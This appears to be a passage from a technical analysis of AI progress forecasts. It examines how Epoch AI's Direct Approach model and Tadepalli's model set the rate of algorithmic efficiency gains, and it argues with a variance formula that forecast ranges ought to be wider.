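R comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's image-classifier study. R has a central value of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, with an 80% range of 0.244 to 0.775 (1.8-fold to 6-fold). This range is close to the study's 95% bootstrap interval when converted to the 80% level. Epoch AI took M and L from an internal poll. In the model's technical specification, M has a median of 0.66 and an 80% range of about 0.35 to 1.24.

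Multiplying R by M gives a median of 1.8-fold a year and an 80% range of about 1.3 to 4.2. On a logarithmic scale, the poll contributes slightly more than half of the variance, so the result depends on staff judgment at least as much as on the bootstrap. The median implies a halving time of almost 14 months, much longer than the 8 months that Ho and colleagues found for language models the following year.

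Epoch AI changed its range for R twice in 2023. It started with an 80% range of 0.35 to 0.75 from a poll, switched to 0.21 to 0.65 from the image-classifier study, and later revised that to 0.244 to 0.775. The technical specification still has the poll's distribution, so someone who copied it would start with a central rate of 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, with 10% of the probability by 2025 and another 10% after 2084. Epoch AI presents these dates as an extrapolation of trends, not as its overall view.

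Tadepalli's model is more sensitive to the rate because it holds compute fixed and its result depends on whether progress crosses a threshold. For AI research to accelerate itself, efficiency must grow faster than research effort. In the central case, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research effort by 0.86 on the natural logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.07. If Tadepalli had used *The Price of Progress*'s estimate for all open-weight models, 0.85-fold a year, instead of its frontier estimate of 3.2-fold, the ratio would have been about 0.3. The choice of models in one regression can therefore reverse the central result.

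### Why a forecast needs a wider range

A confidence interval for the average rate from 2012 to 2023 doesn't allow for changes in the rate. Let G be the number of halvings over the next t years, s the standard error of the past average, τ the typical size of temporary yearly fluctuations, and ω the typical size of a lasting change in the rate each year. If all of these are independent, then:

Var(G) = t²s² + tτ² + ω² × t(t + 1)(2t + 1) / 6

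The preprint's interval corresponds roughly to a rate of 1.43 halvings a year and an s of 0.47. Over five years, this error alone gives a 95% range of about 6-fold to 3,500-fold. If τ is 0.5 and ω is 0.3, the range widens to between 1.4-fold and 15,000-fold. These values for τ and ω are only illustrations, because the historical records contain too little information to estimate either.

The Direct Approach model draws R and M once per simulation and keeps the resulting rate constant until the gain approaches its limit. It therefore accounts for uncertainty about the average rate and an eventual slowdown, but not for other changes in the rate over time.

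It also samples spending growth separately from the rate of algorithmic progress. If the benefits of new algorithms depend on scale, slower spending growth would also slow measured algorithmic progress. Separate sampling would then understate how much effective compute varies. Forethought considers scale dependence weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress.
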